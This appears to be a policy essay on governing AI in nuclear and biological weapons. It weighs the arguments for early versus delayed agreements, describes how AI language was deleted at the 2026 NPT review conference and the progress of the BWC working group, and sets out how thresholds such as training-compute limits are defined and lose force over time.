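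A related difficulty is the pacing problem, the tendency of law to move more slowly than technology. Marchant (2011), in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, argued that emerging technologies were accelerating while legislatures, regulators and courts were, if anything, slowing down. As a result, some problems have obsolete rules and others have none. Shaw and colleagues make the same complaint about arms control, and the failure of the 2026 NPT conference supports their argument. But rules that take years to write can still come too early. The European Union took several years to draft its AI Act, yet one expert in the survey *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) remarked that many people still considered it rushed and too early.

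Canfil disputes that law must fall behind technology. He had 450 professionals in national security law write advice on whether an imaginary treaty about satellites covered an imaginary new device. They readily applied a specific treaty to the device if it was built on familiar technology, but not if it was built on something new. They tended to apply a treaty written in general language in both cases. It made little difference whether they were advising a neutral registry or the government that had invented the device and wanted to use it.

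Canfil finds the same pattern in real treaties. The detailed lists of chemicals in the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 left out novichok, a family of nerve agents that the Soviet Union had developed in secret. After a novichok attack in Britain in 2018, the parties took until June 2020 to extend the lists. Two months later, somebody poisoned the Russian dissident Alexei Navalny with a variant the lists still omitted. Canfil overstates the loophole, because the convention also bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, whether or not it is listed. But this rather supports his point, since the general clause covered novichok from the start.

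An early limit therefore need not predict the technology in detail if it states its purpose broadly. However, the experiment measured only what lawyers would advise, and governments can ignore that advice. The result is also awkward for Shaw and colleagues, who want thresholds as well as standards, because a threshold is a very specific rule.

### Acting now or waiting: an illustration

A hypothetical example shows when waiting makes sense. Suppose negotiators have a 30 per cent chance of drawing a limit well now, and would have a 60 per cent chance in two years because they would know more. Suppose also that the parties could certainly agree today, and let q be the chance that they can still agree in two years. The probability of getting a well-drawn limit is 0.3 if they act now and 0.6 × q if they wait, so waiting is better only if q exceeds 50 per cent.

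This calculation assumes that a badly drawn limit does no harm, which is too optimistic. If a bad limit does a fifth as much harm as a good one does good, acting now is worth 0.3 − (0.7 × 0.2) = 0.16, and waiting is worth q × (0.6 − 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.52 × q. Waiting is then better if q is above about 31 per cent. On the other hand, the calculation ignores the two years without protection that come with waiting. If bad limits are harmless and the parties care about the next ten years, an early limit gives them ten years of protection and a late one eight, which raises the break-even point to 62.5 per cent.

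A provisional limit changes the comparison more. Suppose the parties agree on a limit now, set a revision date two years ahead, and keep the limit in force unless they agree to change it. In 30 per cent of cases, they draw it well the first time. In another 30 per cent, they learn enough by the revision date to repair it, if they can agree on how. If the chance of that agreement is 50 per cent, they end up with a well-drawn limit 45 per cent of the time, and waiting is better only if q exceeds 75 per cent. If revising a limit is as easy as negotiating one from scratch, waiting is never better on these assumptions.

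But the parties may fail to agree when the revision date arrives. If the limit then lapses, as the 1899 ban on bombing from balloons did, they need a new agreement even if the limit was a good one, and agreeing early has gained them only two years of protection. If the limit stays in force, a bad limit may stay too, because a state that wants to change it needs its rivals to agree.

Collingridge favoured decisions that people can correct. His remedies include keeping several options open and choosing technologies whose mistakes are quick to discover and cheap to fix. Genus and Stirling complain that people who cite his dilemma tend to neglect these remedies. Parson similarly wants early controls that regulators can tighten, loosen or redirect as they learn.

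### Lewis: agreements are premature

In August 2026 James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis argued that calls for international agreements on AI were premature. He writes that the Cuban missile crisis frightened American and Soviet leaders who remembered the Second World War, and that this shared fear made a generation of agreements possible. He sees no such common view of AI. China seems to believe it can manage the risks without pausing development, Russia's thinking is unclear, and neither country seems willing to discuss AI seriously with the United States. China might even negotiate just to slow the Americans down. Lewis says that in past talks on conventional arms, China was careful to propose thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. He also argues that adding more countries, or including companies as equals, would make agreement harder.

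Governments that did want an agreement would still have to decide what to put in it. The presidents of China, Russia and the United States could promise not to use AI to develop advanced biological weapons, though Lewis thinks such a promise is unlikely for now. Or negotiators could set performance thresholds for AI, like those for missile range and payload in the Missile Technology Control Regime, an export-control arrangement. Lewis does not think anyone understands AI well enough yet to write thresholds that will last. He also doubts that AI changes the main obstacle to biological weapons, which he considers easy to make but unpredictable and hard to use. Amending the existing nonproliferation agreements would be better, and governments may never need an agreement specifically for AI.

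Lewis is probably right that political conditions were poor in August, and the Shenzhen summit in November produced no rules on AI. But there is some evidence of shared concern below the level of presidents. The Chinese developer Z.AI worked with the safety organisation Concordia AI to write its framework on open models. In it, Tse and colleagues adopt "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes, including biological threats, and cite a United Nations scientific panel's view that shared thresholds are urgently needed. The framework is voluntary and does not commit Beijing to anything.

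The claim that governments must share a scare before they can agree is harder to accept. The leaders who went through the Cuban missile crisis in 1962 were lucky to survive it. Some limits on AI would not require a new fear, because all three governments already recognise the danger of nuclear war, which includes the danger that a software error could start one. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, also draws on Cold War theory to suggest a way to begin without agreement, in which one power restrains itself a little, unasked, and keeps pressing the others to do the same. Even if AI talks took only a fifth of the 25 years that the world needed to get from the first nuclear weapons to the NPT, governments that waited until everyone was ready would finish very late.

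Poor odds today are also a weaker reason to wait than they seem, because governments can usually try again if they fail, although a bitter failure might make the next attempt harder. In the simple illustration, if the parties had only a 40 per cent chance of agreeing now, acting now would be worth 0.12, and waiting would be better whenever q was above 20 per cent. But that calculation assumes that governments get only one attempt.

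Thresholds need not last if the parties have agreed to revise them, so Lewis's objection is much stronger against a permanent treaty than a provisional one. He has a point about existing agreements. If Canfil is right about general language, the BWC already covers a weapon designed with AI, without amendment. But it does not specify what a company should test before releasing a model. Lewis also plays down the threat. Japan used biological weapons in China during the Second World War, and letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001, but he claims that nobody has used a biological weapon apart from attacks on a salad bar and a subway car.

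### Dodge and Hochberg: a disastrous mistake

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, would reject an agreement at any date. They believe that the United States and China want fundamentally different world orders and are competing over AI because it will give them the power to shape one. They argue that China favours AI arms control partly because it is behind in the best models and the hardware to run them, so it gains if everyone slows down. They think China also favours it because it intends to cheat, knowing that American courts will hold American companies to a treaty while the Communist Party makes sure that Chinese companies can ignore it.

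They also consider arms control the wrong tool because it works by counting and capping weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose capability. The same model can write a legal brief and then help to design a protein, and an inspector would find no change in it. They say that an AI model, Claude, largely wrote the section containing this argument, which is no reason to think it wrong. They cite as historical examples Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty, the Soviet Union's poor record of compliance, and the American "Atoms for Peace" programme of the 1950s, which spread nuclear knowledge for peaceful use but ended up helping some weapons programmes.

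Dodge and Hochberg instead want the United States to develop AI as fast as it can while denying its adversaries the inputs to AI. These include advanced chips, the machines that make them, access to cloud computing, and trained people, most of which are in American or allied hands.

Much of this is an argument against capping AI in general, which Shaw and colleagues do not propose. The United States could promise to keep software out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons while still building the best models. Denying chips to China would also do nothing about the software that Washington puts into its own command system, or about a terrorist who uses an American model. Dodge and Hochberg themselves cite a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude for espionage and needed no advanced chips of its own.

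Their own timetable is a reason to negotiate soon. They cite estimates that the American advantage in chips and other inputs has a half-life of five to ten years, and admit that enforcement is currently leaky. A country in that position has more to offer in a bargain now than it will have later. They would answer that a bargain with China is worthless on any terms, and the Soviet biological weapons programme supports this view to some extent.

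How much cheating matters depends on what the honest side has given up. A country that keeps people in charge of its nuclear launches is probably safer for it, whatever its rival does. A company that screens dangerous biology requests gives some protection against terrorists even if a Chinese competitor does not. Dodge and Hochberg's objection is much harder to answer for uses that would give the side that cheats a real military advantage, such as AI that designs better warheads or interprets an enemy's movements faster than people can.

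## Treaty review and how it has dealt with AI

The case for early limits also depends on the existing forums failing to act in time. Governments already meet regularly to review whether the NPT and the BWC are still working, and they could agree limits on AI at those meetings. If the meetings can keep up with the technology, a new forum would mostly duplicate them.

### How review works

Article VIII of the NPT provided for a review conference five years after the treaty came into force and allowed a majority of the parties to call more at five-year intervals, which they have done ever since. A preparatory committee normally meets in each of the three years before a conference. Article XII of the BWC sets up a similar review but, unlike the NPT, requires the parties to take account of new scientific and technological developments relevant to the convention.

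Both reviews work by consensus, so a text passes only if no party objects. The NPT conference's rules allow a two-thirds vote once every effort at consensus has failed, but the parties have avoided voting on their final documents, presumably because a state that lost could ignore the result. Do Hung Viet, the Vietnamese ambassador who presided in 2026, said his goal was "to make everyone equally unhappy", according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

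A successful conference ends with a final document, in which the parties can record how they understand the treaty, promise particular steps or set up further talks. They cannot change the treaty this way. Amending the NPT requires a separate procedure that needs the consent of all five recognised nuclear-weapon states, and the parties have never completed it.

The weight of promises in a final document is disputed. In 2000 the five nuclear-weapon states gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals, which Rauf (2026), in *The Bomb Wins Again*, counts as a legal commitment. But Sethi and Samudra (2026) report in *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* that the five refused to reaffirm it in 2026, and that the draft merely recalled it.

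A text without consensus carries even less weight. In the first paragraph of the United Nations' *Chair's summary* (2024), the chair of a 2024 preparatory session warned that this summary of the discussions was not agreed language. When a conference ends without agreement, the parties remain bound by the treaty and lose only the new understandings they might have reached. The parties last agreed on a substantive final document in 2010, so no agreed NPT review document deals with AI in nuclear command and control.

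### Fifteen days in May

AI had already come up in treaty review before the conference opened in New York on 27 April 2026. The draft that failed in 2022 called for more dialogue on what emerging technologies mean for nuclear risks. At a preparatory meeting in 2025, Thailand warned that AI in nuclear command could lead to "catastrophic escalation", and Brazil and Kazakhstan raised similar concerns. Schiff and Ashtakala (2026), in *The NPT can't ignore emerging technologies anymore*, thought the parties were neglecting AI's benefits. The IAEA already uses machine learning to process large amounts of data. Schiff and Ashtakala suggested a technical dialogue on AI in verification, partly hoping that discussing an easier subject would help the parties make progress on harder ones.

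Viet circulated his first draft on 6 May, unusually early, to leave time for negotiation. It called for effective human control over nuclear weapons at all times. Many states supported this, and several wanted more, according to the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026). They asked for the text to require human control over decisions to use the weapons, and complained that it did too little about AI in command and control. Human control over the weapons does not guarantee human control over those decisions, because a government could keep guards, codes and officers in place while relying mostly on software to judge whether an attack had begun.

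A week later, Viet issued a revised draft that referred to "risks related to nuclear weapons and emerging technologies, in particular artificial intelligence", as the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week* reported. The next revision still called for "full and effective maintenance at all times of human control".

By 21 May, the day before the conference closed, both phrases were gone. Elbahtimy (2026) compared the drafts in *One Day To Go* and found that Viet had cut the operative paragraphs from 93 to 45. The only remaining text on the subject was "discussions on risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies", one item in a list of ways to reduce risk. Viet kept that phrase in the final eight-page draft, which he circulated around midnight.

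Shaw and colleagues write that negotiators removed all language pertaining to AI, while the United Nations reported that the reference to emerging technologies remained. Both accounts are accurate if Shaw and colleagues mean explicit mentions of AI. The remaining reference would have given diplomats a heading under which to discuss AI, but it would not have obliged any government to act on it.

Sethi and Samudra report that Russia objected to the reference to human control as unnecessary. Rauf writes that Russia alone had opposed the language on AI in command and control. Sethi and Samudra list Indonesia, Mexico, Switzerland, South Korea and the Non-Aligned Movement among the supporters of the reference to human control. Cambodia stressed that no state can delegate the decision to use a nuclear weapon to an automated system.

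Sethi and Samudra go further and read the deletion as a sign that the nuclear-armed states as a group want to keep human responsibility as a bargaining chip, particularly since Mexico had pressed the same point in a General Assembly resolution the previous autumn. That is a lot to infer from one state's objection. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) gives some indirect support, describing how the five worked together to strip specific commitments out of the draft. But once Russia had objected, the other four had no need to reveal their positions on human responsibility.

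### Why the conference failed

The final dispute was over Iran. The last draft contained one paragraph in brackets, meaning it had not been agreed, which included the statement that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the American delegation insisted on keeping language that faulted Iran. Iran rejected this language and also objected that Viet had removed a passage about the American and Israeli attacks on Iranian nuclear facilities.

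Viet announced that there was no consensus instead of putting the draft to a decision, which would have forced somebody to block it in public. It was the third review conference in a row to fail. The 2015 conference failed after a dispute over a Middle East conference, and the 2022 one after a dispute over Ukraine. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) calls Iran the main cause of the latest failure but suggests that something else might have blocked the text anyway, since the parties also disagreed over North Korea and the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant.

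This had little effect on the language on AI, which had already been removed. The American delegate said afterwards that the United States had been ready to join a consensus on the final draft. If Washington and Tehran had agreed on wording, the parties might well have adopted an eight-page document that didn't mention human control, and the conference would have been considered a success.

The deletion therefore supports Shaw and colleagues' argument better than the failure does, but it does not quite support their complaint about slowness. Viet put human control into a draft, named AI a week later and took both out again, all within fifteen days, which is quick for diplomacy. One powerful state's objection was enough to get the language removed.

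Parts of the process were slow, even on the preamble, which was easier than the rest of the draft. On the Monday of the final week, Viet invited comments on the draft in order, and delegates had still not finished with the preamble after two full sessions, as Elbahtimy recounts in *The Clock Ticks Down* (2026).

### The working group on biological weapons

Talks on the BWC have gone better, but slowly. The 2022 review conference set up a working group to recommend ways of strengthening the convention, and gave it seven topics, including scientific developments and verification. An earlier attempt to negotiate a binding protocol had collapsed in 2001. The new group has 60 working days for substantive matters over four years, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The last five are 7 to 11 December 2026.

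In his opening remarks to the August session, Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador who chairs the group, mentioned recent reports of people using AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. He warned of a gap between such capabilities and governments' ability to understand how to govern them.

The group's main proposal for closing that gap is a scientific advisory mechanism. It would combine a review group open to all parties with a small reporting committee for the technical work, and its experts would serve as individuals, not as government representatives. UNIDIR (2026), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, held a discussion alongside the August session, where speakers agreed that the mechanism should be strictly advisory. They looked at the 25-member scientific board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Some advised recording experts'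 disagreements openly in final reports.

The parties disagreed about how often the mechanism should report. Some wanted timely annual reports, while others wanted reports to be considered only at the review conference, which meets every five years. The difference is large for AI, because under the second arrangement experts who noticed a dangerous capability in 2028 might have no formal opportunity to tell governments until 2032. On 19 August a small group led by Pakistan found a compromise in which the parties would receive a report every year and the review conference would receive a compilation covering five years.

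That settlement is provisional. Delegates approve paragraphs one at a time, but they are not held to any of them unless they later approve the whole report. By the end of August they had agreed 93.5 per cent of the text, formally or informally. The rest includes some of the hardest questions, such as controls on transfers and whether the new bodies should themselves work by consensus.

The parties have drafted the advisory mechanism and a second mechanism, for promoting international cooperation, to mirror each other, so a dispute about one can delay the other. In August, for instance, the United States objected to letting donors that are not parties to the convention, such as the European Union, contribute to the cooperation fund, although every other delegation that spoke in the plenary wanted a wider pool of donors. The dispute did not concern AI, but it took up some of the few days left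 for agreeing on scientific advice.

Delegates also had to work out what earlier conferences meant by asking for certain reports "biannually", which can mean twice a year or every two years. They consulted the other five language versions to settle it. Smaller delegations had a more serious difficulty when Meyer split the talks into parallel groups, because many of them have only one person in the room most of the time.

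The vast majority of delegations support the general direction of the report, but Iran and Russia have objected in recent sessions. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, said he was optimistic about December but warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". If the group agrees, Meyer wants the 2027 review conference to put some of its decisions into effect immediately. Otherwise they might have to wait for the 2032 conference.

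### Review beside the anticipatory approach

Treaty review and the approach that Shaw and colleagues propose differ in more than their speed:

| | Treaty review | Anticipatory approach |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A date, normally every five years | A capability that somebody is about to release or adopt |
| Participants | States that have joined the treaty | AI companies, governments and security experts |
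| Object | The whole treaty, including disputes unrelated to AI | Particular uses of AI in nuclear and biological matters |
| Decision rule | Consensus in practice | Not specified |
| Speed | Years: 2031 for the NPT, 2027 and 2032 for the BWC | Months, if participants agree |
| Legal force | The treaty is binding; new understandings carry mainly political weight | None until a law, contract or treaty adopts the limit |
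| Legitimacy | Broad: 191 and 189 parties, each with a say | Narrow unless many more countries take part |

The missing decision rule is a weakness. After the first Asilomar conference in April 2026, its secretariat issued seven principles, one of which is that decisions to use nuclear weapons must stay under meaningful human control. So within weeks the secretariat had published much the same idea that the NPT parties had just dropped. It could do this because no government had a veto, but for the same reason no government has to follow the principle. Shaw and colleagues acknowledge that a process shaped mainly by powerful Western states and rich companies would lack legitimacy.

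The pace of releases is the best argument for their approach. In the six months after the NPT conference closed, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June and version 5.2 of each in November. OpenAI released one new model in June and another, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. This incomplete list covers only two companies. At two rounds of releases every six months, each company would complete about twenty rounds before the NPT parties meet again in 2031. Counting releases is a crude measure, since a new model may be no more dangerous in biology than the one before, but somebody has to test each model to find out.

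### What the treaties already cover

A slow review matters less if the treaty already applies to the new technology. The BWC bans weapons according to their purpose. Article I covers biological agents and toxins of any origin or method of production, if their types and quantities have no peaceful justification. The ban therefore covers a pathogen designed with AI on the same terms as one collected from a sick animal, and the parties do not have to meet to extend it.

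The parties have confirmed the broad reading of the convention at their meetings. At the 1986 review conference, they agreed that it applies to artificially created agents as well as natural ones. In 1996 they agreed that it covers genetic engineering and any applications of genome studies.

Canfil, whose experiment favoured general wording, explains why it lasts by distinguishing it from vague wording, though political scientists tend to lump the two together. A general term covers a broad category, but it is still clear whether a new invention belongs to it. Vague terms have unclear boundaries, so each government can choose the reading that suits it.

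The difference between general and specific wording matters because international law normally permits whatever it does not forbid, so a detailed list of banned items also shows what remains allowed. The Geneva Protocol of 1925, at about 350 words, came to cover several new kinds of chemical weapon over five decades without formal amendment. The Chemical Weapons Convention is more than 200 pages long, and extending its lists to novichok required the agreement of the country that had invented it. When the wording is general, a state with a new weapon must accept the restriction or look like a cheat, whereas specific wording forces its rivals to bargain with it to close the gap.

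The BWC does well by this test, but the deleted NPT language does rather badly because "human control" is vague. If a president has a few minutes to accept or reject a response that software recommends, the government will say a human is in control, while its critics will call the human a formality. The phrase might still have been useful as a basis for argument, but it would not have settled much.

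The NPT prohibits the spread of nuclear weapons in general terms, so a state that has promised not to make them breaks that promise whether its engineers design the bomb by hand or with an AI model. But the treaty has no provision on how the five nuclear-weapon states command the weapons they already have, and even a generous interpretation cannot supply one. Canfil's argument therefore does not apply to the use of AI in nuclear command, which may be the more pressing problem.

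Even in biology, the ban on weapons does not directly set rules for AI companies. A company that publishes a biological design tool for drug research does not violate the ban, because its purpose is peaceful, even if a stranger later misuses the tool. Governments have to stop weapons work on their territory, but the convention largely leaves them to decide how. A government could conclude that this requires testing models before release, or that its existing criminal law is enough. Review conferences could narrow the choice by agreeing on good national practice, and the slowness of review does matter for that.

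### Would a faster process be enough?

Annual scientific reports would considerably speed up scientific review under the BWC. They would still only just keep pace with AI, because the best open models are less than a year behind the best closed ones. A report could easily describe a new capability at about the time anyone could download a model that had it. The experts would only advise, so governments would then have to agree on a response, by consensus if they acted through the convention.

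The Netherlands and several other states proposed a smaller speed-up of the NPT review cycle. The next conference would be held in 2030 instead of 2031, with two preparatory sessions instead of three. The proposal found too little support. Rauf thought it was a ploy to give the nuclear-weapon states fewer occasions to answer for their promises on disarmament.

Another reform, which Viet proposed in the draft of 21 May, might have been more useful. Each of the five nuclear-weapon states would have discussed its national report with the other parties in open session, after the United Nations had collected questions. Non-nuclear states could have asked there about AI in command and control. Elbahtimy's *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (2026) describes how, by the next day, the open session had become a "private plenary" and the requirement for interactive discussion had gone. According to Chatham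 House, the United States then tried to save the paragraphs on the review process by moving them into a separate decision, but Russia, China and Iran blocked that too.

Holding the conference every year instead of every five years would not have overcome Russia's objection to the language on human control, because Russia could still have blocked consensus each time. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University, wants states that are serious about limiting military AI to stop waiting for consensus and form a coalition before their armed forces come to depend on the technology. For nuclear decisions, a coalition without Russia, China or the United States would leave out the largest arsenals. A coalition might do better in biology, because the leading AI developers are concentrated in the United States and China. If those two governments enforced rules on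 releasing models, the rules would cover most of the strongest ones, even if Russia and Iran stayed out.

In August, CBW Events heard individual delegates wonder whether to pursue some of the work under the Geneva Protocol if the BWC group fails. Investigations of alleged use, and the scientific advice to support them, would fit under the protocol. It also has no article on peaceful cooperation, so the dispute over the twin mechanisms would not arise. This would be a new use of the protocol, and AI companies would still be outside it.

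The five recognised nuclear-weapon states, whose decisions matter most on the nuclear side, already have their own dialogue, the P5 process. Chatham House recommends using it for modest measures on new technologies. The five do not need the consent of the other 186 NPT parties to promise one another that people will make launch decisions, so they could do it quickly if they were willing. But the dialogue has stalled in recent years, and a faster treaty or a new forum would face the same reluctance from these states.

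Review by consensus can work when the powerful states want it to. In 1985 nuclear arsenals were near their Cold War peak and Israel had recently bombed a safeguarded reactor in Iraq, yet the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to get an agreed document at the NPT review conference. The 1995 review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons produced the ban on blinding lasers, but this came nine years after the first calls for a ban and took much persuasion.

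Shaw and colleagues say their process should strengthen the existing forums, not sidestep them, and the laser case suggests how. A smaller group that includes the companies could work out limits and test them on real models, and governments could then bring the limits that worked to a review conference. However, nine years of preparation would be far too long for AI.

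## Thresholds and standards: what they are and how they fail

Before a small group can pass a tested limit to a treaty conference, it must define the limit precisely enough for rivals to agree on when someone has broken it. Shaw and colleagues want negotiators to set thresholds and standards. A threshold is an agreed point on a measured scale, or a defined event, at which a duty or ban begins. A standard is an agreed way of doing something, such as testing a model or keeping it secure. Most thresholds don't work without a standard, because parties that measure the same thing differently will disagree about whether it has crossed the threshold.

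### The five parts of a threshold

Lewis's example of a performance threshold, the line in the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), has everything such a rule needs. The regime is a voluntary arrangement from 1987 in which 35 states restrict exports of missiles and drones that could carry weapons of mass destruction. Its main threshold has five parts:

1. The thing measured is how far a missile or drone can fly and how much it can carry.
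2. The value is a range of 300 km with a payload of 500 kg.
3. The way of measuring is a set of definitions in a technical annex.
4. The consequence is a "strong presumption to deny" the export.
5. The exporting government decides whether a system is over the line.

Defining the terms takes the most work. The MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) defines a rocket's range as the furthest it could fly with full tanks, on the best trajectory, through a standard atmosphere with no wind. Operational restrictions do not count, so a seller cannot argue that a drone is below the range threshold because its data link stops working after 250 km. The annex also lists which parts of each type of vehicle count as payload. Governments must allow for buyers who trade range for payload, since a missile advertised as carrying 400 kg for 400 km might also carry 500 kg for 300 km.

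These definitions are a standard. Without them, an exporter and its rival could honestly report different ranges for the same missile. Tests of AI models are much less settled. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of treaty proposals, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) note that rewording a test's prompts can change a model's score significantly. A rule for models that score above 80 per cent would mean little until the parties had agreed on the questions, the wording and the number of attempts allowed.

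Some proposed AI thresholds lack several of the five parts. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, define the point at which AI agents "automate most internal research and engineering" at a company. A company reaches this point when losing the agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. The definition is clear, but no company will lay off half of these staff to test whether it has reached the threshold. Clymer and colleagues recommend non-binding safety measures that should be ready by then, but call their thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action".

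### Nuclear thresholds that have lasted

The IAEA plans inspections around the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make an explosive device. For plutonium, this is 8 kg. For uranium, it depends on enrichment, the share of the isotope uranium-235. The threshold is 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, which is enriched to 20 per cent or more, and 75 kg of uranium-235 in uranium below that level.

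A country can hold more than 8 kg of plutonium without breaking a rule, and some hold tonnes of it for peaceful purposes. Crossing that threshold means that inspectors have to come often enough to notice if somebody diverts a significant quantity.

The uranium values have stood since at least 1980, which helps everyone plan. They have been able to last because the physics of a nuclear explosion does not change. But Moore (2025) explains in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that choosing a value also involves judgement and money. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure, because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. If the IAEA adopted 4 kg, it would have to inspect about twice as often. The agency is chronically short of funds, so its member states treat any change as a political matter.

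The 20 per cent line is also partly a convention. The danger of uranium rises gradually with enrichment, and Moore was responding to an article by Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists about the risks of material just below the line. Any sharp limit on a danger that rises gradually will permit some worrying cases.

### "Widespread, long-lasting or severe"

The 1977 convention on environmental modification, known as ENMOD, is the clearest case of a threshold that states set in advance. It bans the hostile use of techniques that manipulate natural processes, for example to cause an earthquake or steer a cyclone. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts in August 1975, when such weapons were still mostly speculative. According to UNODA's *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use*, 78 states have joined.

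Three conditions must hold before the ban applies, as the Red Cross committee, the ICRC (2026), sets out. The purpose must be hostile, the technique must damage another party to the convention, and its effects must be "widespread, long-lasting or severe". Several delegations asked what those words meant. The negotiators answered in a separate set of understandings, which the United Nations' *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use* (1987) reprints:

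- "Widespread" means an area on the scale of several hundred square kilometres.
- "Long-lasting" means a period of months, or approximately a season.
- "Severe" means that people, natural or economic resources, or other assets suffer serious or significant disruption or harm.

Because of the "or", an effect needs to meet only one of these definitions. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, also from 1977, protects the environment in war with nearly the same words but joins them with "and". Jarose recounts in *A Sleeping Giant* that its drafters took "long-term" to mean a decade or more and considered the battlefield destruction in France during the First World War to be outside the ban. The two treaties therefore used almost the same phrase for very different thresholds, and a reader could not tell how different from the words alone.

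The understandings are not part of the binding text, and lawyers still debate their status, but states rely on them in practice. Argentina said in 1976 that it could not accept the draft, partly because of the understandings. It joined in 1987 and declared that it would interpret the three words as the understandings define them.

ENMOD is weaker on the other parts of a threshold. The parties never agreed how to measure a disruption or decide whether it was "serious". A party can ask for a committee of experts, but enforcement depends on the UN Security Council, where a permanent member can veto action against itself. The ban also applies only after damage has occurred, so a threshold of this type would be little use against a pandemic.

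ENMOD's choice of what to measure has caused the most trouble. Iraq did enormous damage when it set fire to oil wells during the 1991 Gulf War, but the legal scholar Laura Edgerton concluded that ENMOD did not cover the fires because Iraq had not deliberately manipulated a natural process. Jarose argues for a broader reading that would cover burning and poisoning. In 1992 states had already accepted that widespread use of herbicides might break the convention, so its general wording did allow for broader readings. Still, critics have called ENMOD a "toothless tiger". The parties have held only two review conferences, in 1984 and 1992, and when the UN Secretary-General later asked whether they wanted a third, fewer than ten said yes.

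### Four things an AI threshold could be based on

Negotiators could base an AI threshold on the computing power used to train a model, the capabilities it has demonstrated, the type of data it was trained on, or a forbidden use.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations. It is attractive as a basis for thresholds because models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and developers can estimate it before training starts. Governments also have some chance of detecting large training runs because only a few suppliers make the chips. According to Scholefield and colleagues, supporters see training compute as an "initial filter" that picks out models for closer examination.

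The European Union has already written a compute threshold into law. Under *Article 51* of its AI Act, as adopted in 2024, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which brings extra duties. The European Commission can also impose these duties on an equally capable model below the threshold. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access, and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

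California set its threshold ten times higher. SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, places transparency duties on developers of general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the total includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. A developer therefore cannot stay under the threshold by relabelling the last stage of training.

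The US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the federal government if they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if they trained it primarily on biological sequence data. The second threshold was lower because a specialised biological design tool can be worrying at a thousandth of the compute of a large chatbot. But a general model that had also learned from a large body of biological data fell under the higher threshold, because biological data was not its primary training material. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

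Most treaty proposals set lower thresholds than these laws do, but they disagree widely on where to set them, because nobody knows how much compute makes a model dangerous. Scholefield and colleagues found suggested starting points from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold range. One draft treaty would ban training above 2.5 × 10^25 operations, a quarter of the level at which California starts requiring disclosures.

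Thresholds based on demonstrated capability are closer to what people fear, but they need good tests, and nobody yet knows how to make tests of dangerous capabilities that are valid, reliable and comprehensive. Testers cannot anticipate every way a model might cause harm. The UK's AI Security Institute has acknowledged that its evaluations cannot certify a model as safe.

A ban on a specific use doesn't need a numerical threshold, because the use is a defined event. The blinding laser protocol works this way, and so would a rule that software must never launch a nuclear weapon. Such a rule doesn't go out of date when models improve. The parties would still need a standard for deciding what counts as the forbidden use, and outsiders may not be able to tell whether it is happening.

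### How a compute threshold decays

A compute threshold goes out of date because developers keep finding more efficient ways to train models. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of r each year, an ability that takes C training operations today will take C / r^t in t years.

If the factor is three, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 3.3 × 10^25 after one year, 1.1 × 10^25 after two, and 4 × 10^23 after five. A developer could match today's most powerful models after one year without coming under California's law, and after a little more than two years without reaching the EU's threshold.

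Threefold is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute after two years | Compute after five years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 2.5 × 10^25 | 3.1 × 10^24 | 3.3 years |
| Threefold | 1.1 × 10^25 | 4.1 × 10^23 | 2.1 years |
| Tenfold | 10^24 | 10^21 | 1 year |

At the threefold rate, regulators would have to lower the threshold by two-thirds every year to keep covering models of the same ability. Yet the pressure in Europe has been to raise it. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). By April 2026, tens of models were about to cross a threshold dating from 2023, and the Commission had not committed to updating it, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory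 threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

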